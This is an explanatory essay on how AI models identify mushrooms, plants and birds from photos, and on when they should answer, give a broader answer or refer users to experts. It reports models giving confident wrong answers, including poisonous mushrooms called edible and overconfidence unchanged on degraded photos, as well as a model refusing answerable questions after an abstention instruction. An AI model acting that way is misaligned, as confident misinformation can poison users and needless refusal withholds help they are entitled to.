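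Low accuracy is not always dangerous. The models correctly named the hornbeam bolete, an edible mushroom, only 9 per cent of the time, but 73 per cent of their answers were other edible species. A forager who believed those answers would still have eaten a safe meal. The models correctly named the poisonous fool's funnel over three times as often, but mistakes about it are far more dangerous.

Muse Spark 1.2 seldom called a poisonous mushroom edible, which Quesma attributes to how often it declined to guess. An earlier version, Muse Spark 1.1, also did best at handing over cases in the radiology test described above. Declining is often the right response to a single photo, so the low rate counts in the model's favour, but it doesn't show that the model is better at recognising poisonous mushrooms.

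Suppose one model names a species for each of 100 poisonous mushrooms and gives the name of an edible species for 12 of them. Another names a species for only 20 of the 100 and gives an edible one for 5. The second model makes fewer dangerous mistakes, but 25 per cent of the names it gives are dangerous, compared with 12 per cent for the first. The second is safer for a forager who accepts a refusal, but more dangerous for one who keeps sending photos until it gives a name. A test should therefore report how often a model declines to name a species, separately for edible and poisonous mushrooms, and how often the names it gives are wrong.

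The test was also limited to naming species. The models never had to say whether a mushroom was safe, so the "edible" mistakes come from looking up the names they gave. A chatbot talking to a forager would usually add a warning. In *用AI鉴别毒蘑菇，结果人进了ICU* (2026), the Chinese site 千龙网 gave one mushroom photo to several AI tools. Some called the mushroom poisonous, some named only a genus and some explained how to identify it, but all included safety advice.

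The mix of species also differs from what foragers pick. The fatal dapperling gets about as many photos as the chanterelle, and the list includes ergot, a grain fungus that people don't gather for food. The 12 per cent error rate therefore applies only when the mushroom is poisonous. The share of all "edible" answers that are wrong depends on how many poisonous mushrooms people photograph. The photos are also public, and if some models trained on them, the scores are too high.

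Neither Quesma nor the Australian researchers tested how well a mycologist would do with the same photos. Quesma warns that a single photo may not be enough even for an expert, and the Danish atlas does not rely on photos alone. A model that matched an expert on these photos might therefore still score well below 100 per cent.

### When the name is right

To decide whether a mushroom is safe to eat, a chatbot has to identify the species and then judge whether it is poisonous. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that mistakes a destroying angel for a white button mushroom when a blind person asks about it. This user can't check the gills to catch the mistake.

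For the second step, a text-trained model can draw on books that list edible species, but the books disagree about some of them, so even a perfect identification may not tell a forager whether a mushroom is safe to eat. The yellow knight is on both the Polish list of mushrooms for sale and Wikipedia's list of deadly ones. *Toxic Potential of Traditionally Consumed Mushroom Species* explains that nobody can pick out the safe individual mushrooms by ordinary means or predict which eaters will fall seriously ill, and concludes that the risk isn't worth taking.

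Edible species also make people ill. *Epidemiology and clinical aspect of mushroom poisonings in South Sardinia* covers cases from 2011 to 2021, of which 81 came from toxic species, 45 from inedible ones and 60 from edible ones. Researchers generally blame poisonings from edible species on bad transport, storage or cooking. Claypool points out that beginners often find mushrooms that are past their best, and that some puffballs are edible only when young.

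After eating honey mushrooms that he had identified with books, websites and an app, he felt unwell and read about the deadly funeral bell, which can grow in the same places. He then became dizzy and called an ambulance. His identification was correct, and he attributed his symptoms to undercooked mushrooms and panic. A chatbot that identifies the species correctly should therefore also explain how to cook it and what condition it should be in, which books cover.

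### Plants

Plant apps have generally done better than mushroom apps, though not on the toxic plants a forager most needs to recognise. *A repeatable scoring system for assessing Smartphone applications* describes an earlier test on 17 toxic plants, in which Plant Snap identified one and Plant Net eight. In the paper's own test, no app consistently identified foxglove, a poisonous plant whose leaves people have mistaken for comfrey. That test covered six apps and 38 species, according to Scimex's summary, *Using plant ID apps to forage could land you a deadly dinner*. Even the most accurate apps were wrong about one time in eight, and accuracy varied most when the photo showed only leaves.

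In *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys*, Wanigasinghe, Haughland and colleagues (2026) tested two free apps on 5,291 photos of 119 plant species. The photos came from 54 plots in Alberta, Canada, each smaller than a square metre. Two botanists identified the plants while another team photographed the same individuals, including young and damaged ones that most tests avoid. Flora Incognita's first answer was right 79.2 per cent of the time and iNaturalist's 66.5 per cent.

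Wanigasinghe and colleagues compare this with 90 to 95 per cent for experts, a range taken from a review of 59 earlier studies. The experts in those studies had the living plant in front of them. Even so, the Alberta botanists took specimens back to the laboratory and refined about 11 per cent of their field identifications. The comparison is fair for someone choosing between an app and a botanist on site, but it doesn't show how well a botanist would identify plants from the photos.

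Some choices in the study made the apps look better. The researchers merged species that they thought nobody could distinguish using field photos, so confusing them didn't count as an error. They also left out 209 photos for which Flora Incognita's best answer scored too low for the app to show it. Counting those as failures would lower its accuracy from 79 to about 76 per cent. On the other hand, Flora Incognita had never been trained on seven of the species, so taking more careful photos would not have helped it identify them.

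Photos that showed flowers or other reproductive parts raised accuracy by 8.9 points for Flora Incognita and 17.1 for iNaturalist. They helped most with grasses and similar plants. Foragers often can't take such photos, because they want young leaves and pick them before the plant has flowered.

Using several photos of the same plant raised accuracy by 6 per cent for iNaturalist and 1.7 per cent for Flora Incognita. The researchers simply averaged each species' scores over the photos:

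S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n

Suppose a leaf photo gives species A a score of 0.55 and species B 0.40, while a flower photo gives A 0.15 and B 0.80. The averages are 0.35 for A and 0.60 for B, so adding the flower photo changes the answer from A to B. Flora Incognita already asks users for photos of different plant parts. iNaturalist accepts several photos but analyses each one separately, so its users would not get the benefit of combining them.

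Flora Incognita also uses its scores to decide how to reply. If the best score is below 0.2, it names nothing. Between 0.2 and 0.7, it offers more than one candidate, so in the example above the user would see both species. The app therefore gives different kinds of answer to clear and unclear photos, which RealBirdID's models mostly failed to do. As with BirdNET, a score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70 per cent chance of being right. A list of candidates helps foragers only if it shows which are poisonous, because someone hoping for food may settle on the edible one.

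Wanigasinghe and colleagues reviewed 14 earlier app studies, which reported accuracies from 44 to 98.8 per cent, with an average of 73.5. An app's advertised accuracy therefore means little unless you know which plants and photos it was tested on.

### What people would do without a model

A model that makes dangerous mistakes might still be safer than the person asking. Schanz and Remmele (2026), in *Low fungal knowledge and limited identification skills*, showed pictures of 12 native fungi to a representative sample of 747 people in Germany. On average, participants named two of the 12, or 16.7 per cent, and 26 per cent couldn't name any. Schanz and Remmele accepted the genus as correct, so the species-level score would have been lower, though some people might have done better with real mushrooms.

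The participants judged edibility correctly 36 per cent of the time. Of the verdicts they gave, 72.8 per cent were right, which implies that they gave none for about half the pictures. They called edible nearly 29 per cent of the toxic or inedible species on which they gave a verdict. Quesma's best models called about 12 per cent of poisonous mushrooms edible.

The two tests used different species and pictures, and the German one counted harmless but inedible mushrooms along with toxic ones. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a leading chatbot's guess is usually better than a layperson's. This is a serious argument for letting chatbots help, because someone who is going to eat the mushroom anyway might be safer after asking.

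But most people who don't know a mushroom don't eat it. About a third of the participants said they had never collected mushrooms because they lacked the knowledge. Without a chatbot's answer, they would leave the mushroom in the wood, which is safe. A chatbot that gives a confident name could take away their reason for caution without giving them the skill to notice when the name is wrong.

The 45 per cent who had collected mushrooms were better at identifying them, but collecting, age, gender, nature connectedness and living in the country together explained only about 9 per cent of the differences in skill. So a user who tells a chatbot "I've been picking for years" gives it only weak evidence that they can check its answer.

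In Schanz and Remmele's results, 67.9 per cent of participants were wrong or unsure about whether the death cap is edible. Their discussion says that two-thirds judged it edible, but the 67.9 per cent includes people who were unsure, and they may well leave it alone. Only 11.2 per cent were wrong or unsure about the fly agaric, the red mushroom with white spots. Participants tended to think that dull-coloured mushrooms were edible, and the death cap is fairly dull. A chatbot could usefully correct that belief without identifying a mushroom.

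### Poisonings after an app's advice

Claypool describes a family of four in Oregon who went to hospital in 2015 after eating toxic mushrooms that an app had reportedly misidentified. In 2022, a man in Ohio needed emergency treatment after an app misidentified deadly amanitas, possibly destroying angels. In 2026, according to 千龙网, a man in the Chinese province of Zhejiang cooked wild mushrooms that an AI tool had labelled non-toxic, and went into intensive care with kidney failure and muscle breakdown. 新浪网's *被AI识图误导，食用有毒菌后进ICU* (2026) reported that after several such cases, disease-control offices in a number of places told people not to use AI tools to judge whether wild fungi are edible.

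千龙网 sets the Zhejiang case beside one from Hong Kong. A woman noticed an unfamiliar little crab in her family's cooked seafood and asked an AI tool, which identified it as a highly poisonous species, so she threw the whole dish away. Her tool may have been no more accurate than the man's. But she was looking for a reason not to eat, while he was looking for permission to eat, so a mistaken warning would have lost her only a plate of seafood.

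Nobody knows how common either kind of case is. Leduc (2026), in *Cueillette de champignons*, blames AI for a surge of poisonings in the French region of Nouvelle-Aquitaine, where the authorities counted 211 in October and strongly advised against using recognition apps. The count doesn't show how many of those people had used one, and a good mushroom season also brings more pickers and more mistakes. Mushroom poisoning was common long before chatbots. Claypool cites 133,700 American cases between 1999 and 2019, of which about 700 caused significant harm and 52 were fatal. None of these figures include people who avoided a dangerous meal because of an app.

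The cases show that a confident wrong answer can put people in hospital, but not whether chatbots have raised or lowered the total number of poisonings. To find out, poison centres would need to ask every caller how they identified the mushroom, including those who turn out to have eaten something harmless.

### How poison centres identify a mushroom

Poison centres, like chatbots, have to give advice about mushrooms they haven't seen. The American service Poison Control suggests the app PictureThis to people who don't know a plant's name, but says in *Plant Identification Help* that it is "hesitant to rely on a plant-identification app alone" for a possible poisoning. For emergencies, it sends people to a Facebook group where volunteer experts identify plants and mushrooms from photos but don't give medical advice.

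The group asks callers for clear close-ups from several angles, with a coin or ruler for scale, showing the whole mushroom, its stem, gills and cap, and the place where it grew. It also asks for their location, who ate the mushroom, how long ago, and any symptoms. Helping a frightened parent gather this quickly takes no skill at identifying mushrooms, so a chatbot could do it.

Quick access to an expert seems to make a large difference. In the Sardinian study, hospitals could call on a mycologist service straight away and identified the species or family of mushroom in 98.78 per cent of cases. Studies from places where a mycologist's opinion was hard to get report identification rates of only 10 to 27 per cent. The places differ in other ways, and the Sardinian researchers only presume that the service explains their result. Still, the gap is a good reason for a chatbot to refer people to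 an identifier they can reach. If their town has no mycologist, the chatbot should tell them how to send photos to one elsewhere.

After a meal, the timing of symptoms is as important as the mushroom's name. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* (Dimitrova, Cherneva and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens after someone eats a death cap or another mushroom with the same type of poison. The person feels well for the first eight to ten hours on average, and occasionally for more than a day. Vomiting and diarrhoea follow for up to two days. The person then seems to recover, but the poison keeps damaging the liver and kidneys, and several organs may later fail.

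This course of events could easily mislead a chatbot. With these poisons, neither "I ate it last night and I feel fine" nor "I was sick but I'm better now" is reassuring, although the first sounds like evidence that the mushroom was safe and the second sounds like the end of an ordinary stomach upset. The Australian newspaper article reports that the advice in Victoria is to call the poisons centre without waiting for symptoms. People who learn about mushrooms by eating them also get slow and misleading feedback, so years of survival are weaker evidence of a forager's skill than years of correctly sorted chicks are of a chick sexer's.

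Hospitals don't always need to know which species a patient ate. Dimitrova and colleagues describe a Slovak study of 698 patients with suspected death cap poisoning, in which a urine test for the toxin missed no cases between 6 and 47 hours after the meal. A blood test had no diagnostic value. Dimitrova and colleagues accept apps as an aid in deciding how urgent a case is, but not as a substitute for an expert, a toxicology test or a doctor's judgement. Once someone has eaten the mushroom, a chatbot should therefore refer them to a poison centre or hospital first. The search for a mycologist can go on at the same time.

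Sending everyone to a poison centre can overload the centres, as happened in France in 2026. Calls rose by as much as 140 per cent, according to Korvaul (2026), in *Pourquoi les centres antipoison sont submergés d'appels depuis plusieurs mois ?*. Jonniaux (2026), in *À cause de l'IA, les centres antipoison sont saturés*, reports that activity doubled at some centres after Google introduced its AI-written search summaries in France, and that the calls were often about minor concerns. In examples from Noovo Info's *Manger du moisi, c’est grave?* (2026), one caller asked about a yogurt a day past its date, and another about a salad that had contained a slug. According to Boursorama's *Manger du moisi, c'est grave ?* (2026), the calls have exhausted the staff, and the centres have asked the authorities for help.

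Eating a slug in a salad is much less dangerous than eating a death cap, and a chatbot that refers both people to a poison centre makes it harder for the one who ate the death cap to get through. The forager with the white mushroom has not eaten it yet and can wait until the weekend to show it to a mushroom society. If a child has already bitten into the mushroom, the chatbot should give the poison centre's number in its first sentence.

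## Choosing between an answer, a broader answer and a referral

A chatbot should be more confident before calling a mushroom edible than before naming a bird, because a mistake could do more harm. If it is 90 per cent sure in each case, it should usually name the bird but should not call the mushroom safe. A short calculation converts the harm from a mistake into a minimum level of confidence.

### How sure a model needs to be

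Suppose a right answer is worth g to the user, a wrong one costs l, and no answer is worth zero. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering is worth on average

pg − (1 − p)l

This is more than zero only when

p > l ÷ (g + l)

C. K. Chow published an equivalent rule in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it with a penalty of 1 for a mistake and c for declining to answer, so a model should answer only when p is above 1 − c. If c is 0.2, p must be above 80 per cent. The decision is the same at 88 per cent as at 96, so the model's estimate of p only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold.

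In a birder's private list, a wrong name might do about as much harm as a right one does good. Then g and l are equal and the minimum is 50 per cent, as it is for a fully confident answer in RadLE 2.0. If being poisoned by a wild mushroom is 10,000 times as bad as a meal is good, the minimum is 10,000 ÷ 10,001, or 99.99 per cent. A model that is 99 per cent sure falls far short. If 10,000 people ate on its advice, 9,900 would enjoy a meal and 100 would be poisoned, which on this scale is as bad as losing a million meals.

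The figure of 10,000 is only an illustration, but a figure of 1,000 would still require 99.9 per cent. No existing test comes close to showing that a chatbot is this reliable. Even 1,040 correct "edible" verdicts in a row, one for each of Quesma's photos, would be compatible with a true error rate of about 0.3 per cent. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 with the usual 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 correct verdicts in a row.

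The minimum applies to each answer separately rather than to mushrooms in general. A forager wrongly told to leave a mushroom alone loses one meal, so a model can give that advice even when it estimates only a 1 per cent chance that the mushroom is poisonous.

### Why models guess anyway

Most tests of language models give credit for correct answers and none for "I don't know". A wrong answer also scores nothing, so l and the minimum confidence are both zero, and a model should always guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this is one reason models still make things up, because developers choose and tune models by such scores. Of ten widely used tests they examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. On a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy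 than GPT-5-mini, even though it was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It answered almost everything, while GPT-5-mini declined more often and made far fewer mistakes.

One proposal is to tell the model the scoring rule along with the question. If a right answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses L points, the minimum confidence for answering is L ÷ (1 + L), so penalties of 1, 3 and 9 correspond to 50, 75 and 90 per cent. An earlier version of the argument, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), suggests an instruction that begins "Answer only if you are > t confident". It also notes that a broader answer can express uncertainty, as when someone who doesn't know a date replies "sometime in autumn".

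Kalai and colleagues gave four models 4,326 factual questions to show how accuracy scores discourage caution. They then had each model answer twice and decline if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
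| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who ranks models by accuracy would reject it. With the check, Gemini 3 Pro gave 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. The check is worthwhile whenever a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

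Telling the models the penalty was not enough to make them cautious. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. The models are about a year old, and the questions were about obscure facts rather than pictures. Better scoring also can't help a model that can't tell when it may be wrong. In RealBirdID, most models were about as confident on photos that experts couldn't identify as on the others.

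### When a referral is worth it

A referral makes sense if someone else is more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that, when all mistakes cost the same and asking is free, a system makes the fewest errors by deferring whenever its own best probability is no higher than the expert's chance of being right about that case. They also allow for a cost of asking. If the expert is right with probability e and asking costs c, a referral beats the model's own answer when

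(e − p)(g + l) > c

Suppose a model puts the chance that it has identified a bird correctly at 80 per cent, and a local birder would be right 95 per cent of the time. With g and l both equal to 1, the left side is 0.15 × 2, or 0.3. The referral is worthwhile only if the trouble of asking is less than 30 per cent of the value of the right name, and many people would rather have the chatbot's answer now.

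Suppose the model is 95 per cent sure that a mushroom is edible, and a mycologist's verdict would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. With l at 10,000 meals, the referral is better than the model's answer by about 490 meals, which would justify a long drive. But eating the mushroom on the mycologist's word still loses nine meals on average, so throwing it away is better than either. A referral therefore has to be better than giving no answer, as well as better than the model's answer.

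A good mycologist also passes this test by sometimes declining to answer, so what matters is how often they are wrong when they call a mushroom edible. If they approve 60 per cent of specimens and one approval in 100,000 is wrong, a visit is worth 0.54 meals on average. That is hardly worth the journey for a forager who has one mushroom and only wants dinner, but the trip could easily be worthwhile for someone who has a full basket or wants to learn.

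The value of e should reflect the evidence the expert will have. Mozannar and Sontag allow for an expert who has information the model lacks, such as a mycologist holding the whole mushroom. Their method trains a model on records of an expert's past decisions, so the model can concentrate on the cases the expert gets wrong. Chatbot developers seldom have such records for "your local mushroom society" and will have to rely on published studies of similar experts.

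Waiting for advice can do harm. Suppose someone has already eaten the mushroom, a wrong decision does 1,000 units of harm, and each hour without advice does 20. If a mycologist replies in 12 hours and is right 99 per cent of the time, the expected harm is 250 units, with 10 from errors and 240 from waiting. If a poison centre answers in six minutes and gives the right advice 90 per cent of the time, the expected harm is 102 units, so the centre is the better referral despite making more mistakes.

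If the user can't reach an expert but doing nothing is safe, such as leaving a wild mushroom unpicked, the model can decline with little harm. But suppose a nurse at a remote clinic has an X-ray, no radiologist, and one evening to decide whether to send a patient with a possible collapsed lung to hospital. If missing a collapsed lung is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary transfer, the nurse should send the patient whenever the chance of a collapse is above about 2 per cent. Working out that threshold takes no skill with X-rays. Referring the nurse to a radiologist wouldn't help, but a model that can't give a reliable diagnosis still could, if it can reliably tell whether the chance is above the threshold.

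### Adding up the species

A model's confidence may be too low to name a species but high enough to name a broader group. In *Hedging Your Bets*, Deng, Krause and colleagues built an image classifier that varies how specific its answers are. It calculates a probability for each of the narrowest categories, then gets the probability of each broader category by adding up those of the narrow categories it contains.

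Imagine a classifier that knows 16 birds, four of which are *Empidonax* flycatchers, and gives these probabilities for a photo:

| Species | Probability |
|---|---|
| Willow flycatcher | 45% |
| Alder flycatcher | 40% |
| Least flycatcher | 5% |
| Acadian flycatcher | 3% |
| The 12 other birds together | 7% |

When the stakes are equal, the probability of willow flycatcher falls just short of the 50 per cent needed to name the species. The probabilities for the four flycatchers add up to 93 per cent, so the classifier can name the genus.

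By the same logic it could answer "bird" and always be right. To prevent this, Deng and colleagues reward each correct answer according to how much it narrows things down:

reward = log₂(all species) − log₂(species that the answer leaves open)

Here a species earns 4 bits, the genus 2 and "bird" 0. Multiplying each reward by the probability that the answer is right gives 1.8 for willow flycatcher and 1.86 for the genus, so the genus scores highest. A developer who wants fewer mistakes can add the same bonus to every reward before multiplying, which favours answers that are more likely to be right. With a bonus of 4, the genus scores 5.6, "bird" 4 and the species 3.6. With a bonus of 40, "bird" scores highest. The program searches for the bonus that produces the accuracy the developer asked for.

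On a test with 1,000 categories and a target of 90 per cent accuracy, the classifier gave the most specific answer for 28 per cent of pictures and a broader one for 55 per cent. It labelled the other 17 per cent "entity", which is true of everything. Current models would give specific answers more often, but they face the same trade-off between specificity and accuracy.

The reward for more specific answers also guards against models scoring well by guessing a broad group. In the tests by Rayeed and colleagues, half of the pictures in one set showed chordates, the group that includes all animals with backbones. A model that answered "chordate" every time without looking would have been right half the time.

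The best answer may be a pair of species that isn't a scientific group. "Willow or alder flycatcher" has an 85 per cent probability and narrows the choice to two species, so it scores 2.55, well above the genus. A classifier that can choose only from the official species, genera and families can't give that answer unless a developer adds the pair as a category.

By default, models may give more specific answers than the evidence supports. *TerraIncognita* (2025) describes a leading model identifying a specimen as a species found more than 1,000 kilometres to the north, while an expert suspected it belonged to a species nobody had yet described.

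### Grouping by what the user will do

For a forager, adding up the species in a genus can produce an answer that is almost certainly right and of no use. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities for a mushroom:

| Species | Genus | Probability | If eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grisette | *Amanita* | 60% | Edible when cooked |
| Caesar's mushroom | *Amanita* | 15% | Edible |
| Death cap | *Amanita* | 15% | Deadly |
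| Destroying angel | *Amanita* | 5% | Deadly |
| Field mushroom | *Agaricus* | 5% | Edible |

"It's an amanita" has a 95 per cent chance of being right, but the genus includes both edible and deadly species. The forager needs to know the combined probability of the deadly species, which is 20 per cent, or 2,000 times the 0.01 per cent limit implied by the earlier stakes. The useful broader answer is "this could be a deadly amanita, so don't eat it". Naming only the most likely species, which is edible, would have hidden the danger.

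Deng and colleagues' method allows for this because a developer can choose the rewards to suit the purpose, but the groups have to change too. The funeral bell and the edible sheathed woodtuft belong to different genera, so a "dangerous" category has to cut across genera. It should also include some probability for species the classifier has never learned. For scans, the broader answer might be "this needs another test", which can be clear even when the diagnosis is not.

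### Where the confidence comes from

All of these calculations need reliable probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which is impossible in practice. A developer can instead check calibration, meaning that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time, and ranking, meaning that right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time and always reports 90 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes.

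There are several ways to estimate a model's confidence in an answer. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each, so a developer with access to those probabilities can average them across the answer. Anyone can ask the model to state its confidence. A developer can also ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers have the same meaning, but this takes more computing.

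In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open vision-language models on medical images by sampling 20 answers to each question. All were overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-32B had an average confidence of 95 per cent but was right 65 per cent of the time. Larger models were not consistently better calibrated, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor other changes to the prompt reliably helped.

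Recalibration did help. It uses questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts a model's confidence into its observed accuracy. On open-ended questions, it cut the average gap between mid-sized models' stated confidence and their accuracy from 42 points to 4. But the curve can't change which answers rank highest. If a model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, recalibration can only lower all the scores together, so any minimum score for answering will block either every answer or none. Byun and colleagues improved the ranking by adding a second score for whether the answer was grounded in the image. Swap tests measure the same property, so they may help in choosing when to answer as well as which model to use.

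Yang and Han (2026) found in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* that stated confidence also depends little on the model's own reasoning. A model can write that it ought to recheck something, reach a wrong answer, and still report high confidence. Training can reduce the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which fell from 42 to 10 points on Qwen3-VL models in *VL-Calibration* (2026). But Yang and Han warn that calibration training can make confidence even less sensitive to the reasoning, and that the usual measures won't detect this.

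Token probabilities may distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than a model's stated confidence does. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026), two small models identified dishes in clean photos and in photos that Ferdous had blurred, darkened or otherwise degraded. Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence was 87 to 90 per cent in every condition. In photos with severe glare, its token probability was higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one 91 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for its stated confidence. The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because each condition had only about 100 photos and the model made very few mistakes, with just one on the clean photos.

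On very dark photos, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99 to 22 per cent, slightly worse than guessing among the four options, while both kinds of confidence hardly changed. Foragers often take photos under trees in poor light. Ferdous sensibly recommends checking a photo's brightness before giving it to the model, instead of relying on the model's confidence afterwards.

### Lists with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a list of candidates with a known chance of including the right one, even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. The developer scores a set of photos of known species, usually by subtracting from 1 the probability that the model assigned to the true species. With 99 photos and a target of 90 per cent, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.93, the model lists every species it gives a probability of at least 7 per cent. For the flycatcher photo,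 the list would be willow and alder, the same answer a good birder would give.

The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although the lists may then be long (*Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models*, 2026). It requires new photos to be like the ones used to set the cut-off (*Data-Driven Calibration of Prediction Sets in Large Vision-Language Models*, 2025). For example, a cut-off set on sharp photos from a fungus atlas may fail on a beginner's snapshots.

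The guarantee also holds only on average, not for each category separately, as *Conformal Predictions for Human Action Recognition with Vision-Language Models* (2025) stresses. If 2 per cent of the photos show death caps, the lists could omit the death cap every time and still include the right species for 98 per cent of photos. A cut-off of 7 per cent would also have dropped the destroying angel from the list for the mushroom above. Developers can partly fix this by giving some species more weight. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) did so for the rarest tenth of species in a set of plant photos and reached its target for them. Developers could do the same for the deadliest species, but a 99.99 per cent guarantee for death caps alone would require at least 9,999 photos of them.

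### Looking it up instead of remembering

A model may not need to remember what thousands of species look like if it can look them up. In *DeepTaxon*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses 400,000 labelled photos of 10,000 species. Like *FieldGuideRAG*, it searches for likely candidates and shows the model labelled photos of them. The model sees four photos of each of the 16 species that look most similar. It writes out its reasoning, then picks a species or reports that none matches.

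| Method | Correct species |
|---|---|
| Take the closest match from the search | 34.6% |
| Show the candidates to an untrained model | 24.9% |
| Show them to the same model after training | 60.1% |

The "untrained" model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had no special training in comparing photos. It did worse than a system that simply took the closest match, and it was generally less accurate when shown more candidates. After training, more candidates helped. A developer who only attaches a photo library to a chatbot may therefore make its identifications worse.

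The collection is easy to change. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with a collection of flowers, the model named 99 per cent of flowers correctly without further training. A developer could add a newly arrived poisonous species the same way.

The system often fails to detect that the right species is missing from its collection. It detected this for 49 per cent of flowers, 43 per cent of dogs and 16 per cent of butterflies, and gave the rest the name of something in the collection. It almost never made this mistake with cars or aircraft, which look nothing like the species in the collection. A mushroom collection that lacked one deadly species would therefore be most dangerous if it included an edible look-alike.

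Models that look up text have a similar problem. In *CLADE* (2026), three small language models answered questions about species with the help of a retrieved page. They declined almost every question when the page contained nothing relevant, but when it named only the broader group, the answers they offered were right 22 to 28 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among five options. Partial evidence led them to guess when they should have given the broader group named on the page.

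### What too much caution costs

A chatbot that declined nearly everything would avoid dangerous answers, but its users would lose the right answers too. If a model names garden birds correctly 70 per cent of the time and the stakes are equal, refusing 1,000 requests avoids 300 mistakes and withholds 700 right answers. A minimum accuracy of 99.99 per cent, chosen with mushrooms in mind but applied to every question, would make the model refuse these bird requests. Even a mild instruction can make a model refuse too often. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), a small test of older models, telling GPT-4o to abstain when it lacked evidence also made it decline 10 per cent of the questions it could have answered.

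Chow's rule counts a refusal as zero, which is correct only if the user then does something harmless. If the user will act anyway, the model's answer should be compared with what they would do without it. Suppose 1,000 people each hold a poisonous mushroom and eat it if they think it is edible. About 290 would eat it if they relied on their own judgement and had the same error rate as Schanz and Remmele's participants. About 120 would eat it if they relied on a chatbot with the error rate of Quesma's best models.

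That comparison seems to favour answering because it assumes that everyone who gets no answer relies on their own judgement. If only 10 per cent do and the rest throw the mushroom away, refusing leads to 29 poisonings, compared with 120 from answering. Refusing is safer unless more than about 41 per cent of people would go ahead on their own judgement. That figure is rough because the two error rates come from different tests, and nobody seems to have measured what share of foragers would go ahead.

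The chatbot can also warn people about the deadly species that the mushroom might be, without ever telling anyone that it is safe to eat. This is better than naming the mushroom or refusing to answer, because it keeps most of the benefit for people who would otherwise have trusted their own judgement and gives nobody a new reason to eat the mushroom.

Unnecessary referrals also take experts' time and delay other people, such as callers to a busy poison centre, so a developer should count both as drawbacks of referral.

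## Telling the user, and what users do with the warning

A referral protects the forager only if they understand it and act on it. A model may say "I can't be certain" or "your photo doesn't show the base of the stem" because of the same low probability, but only the second helps the forager decide what to do next.

### What the user needs to know

A useful reply covers what evidence the model has, what is missing, whether the gap is in the evidence or the model's skill, what would settle the question, and who should decide. The table shows these points for the forager's photo, taken from above, and for a clear photo of the gills sent to a model that judges their colour poorly.

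| | Photo from above | Clear photo of the gills |
|---|---|---|
| What the model has | The top of the cap, and the forager's word that the gills are white | The gills, in daylight |
| What is missing | The stem, any ring, and the base | Nothing that an expert would need to judge the colour |
| Where the gap lies | In the photo | In the model, which confuses white with cream |
| What would settle it | The whole mushroom, dug up | A trained eye on the same photo |
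| Who should decide | A mycologist or mushroom society | An experienced identifier, who could be online |

Sending the first photo to a mycologist would not help. A mycologist who saw the second could tell the colour of the gills, but not whether the mushroom is safe to eat.

The models in RealBirdID often gave the wrong reason, so developers shouldn't leave the model to work it out. They can instead give it a list of the features that experts need to tell each group of look-alikes apart, and have it report which of them the photo shows. The developer has to test beforehand, on photos that experts can read, whether the model can judge those features.

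### Three replies to one photo

Suppose the chatbot's best guess is a field mushroom. It could simply give the name:

> This is a field mushroom (*Agaricus campestris*). It's edible and very good fried in butter.

It could add a generic disclaimer:

> This looks like a field mushroom (*Agaricus campestris*), which is edible. I'm an AI and can make mistakes, so please consult an expert before eating any wild mushroom.

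Or it could make a specific referral:

> Don't eat this mushroom. Your photo shows only the top of the cap, and the white gills you describe fit some edible species and also the death cap, which can kill. Nobody could call it safe without seeing the stem and its base. Dig up the whole mushroom, including the part below ground, and show it to a mycologist or your local mushroom society. If anyone has already eaten some, ring a poison centre now, even if they feel well.

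A field mushroom's gills start pink and turn dark brown, so the name in the first reply conflicts with the forager's own description, though a beginner is unlikely to notice.

The disclaimer in the second reply is true, but it would be just as true below a photo of a robin, so the forager can't learn from it that this answer is riskier than most, or why. The forager may also remember the word "edible" and forget the rest.

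The third reply doesn't name an edible species that the forager might rely on. It starts with the instruction not to eat because it is much longer than the others, and a forager in a hurry may stop after the first sentence. Nobody seems to have tested these three replies on foragers. The evidence on how people respond comes mostly from quizzes, medical questions and scans.

### What chatbots write by default

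Models rarely include this kind of detail unless asked. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones. Of the answers without a hedge, 40.2 per cent were wrong.

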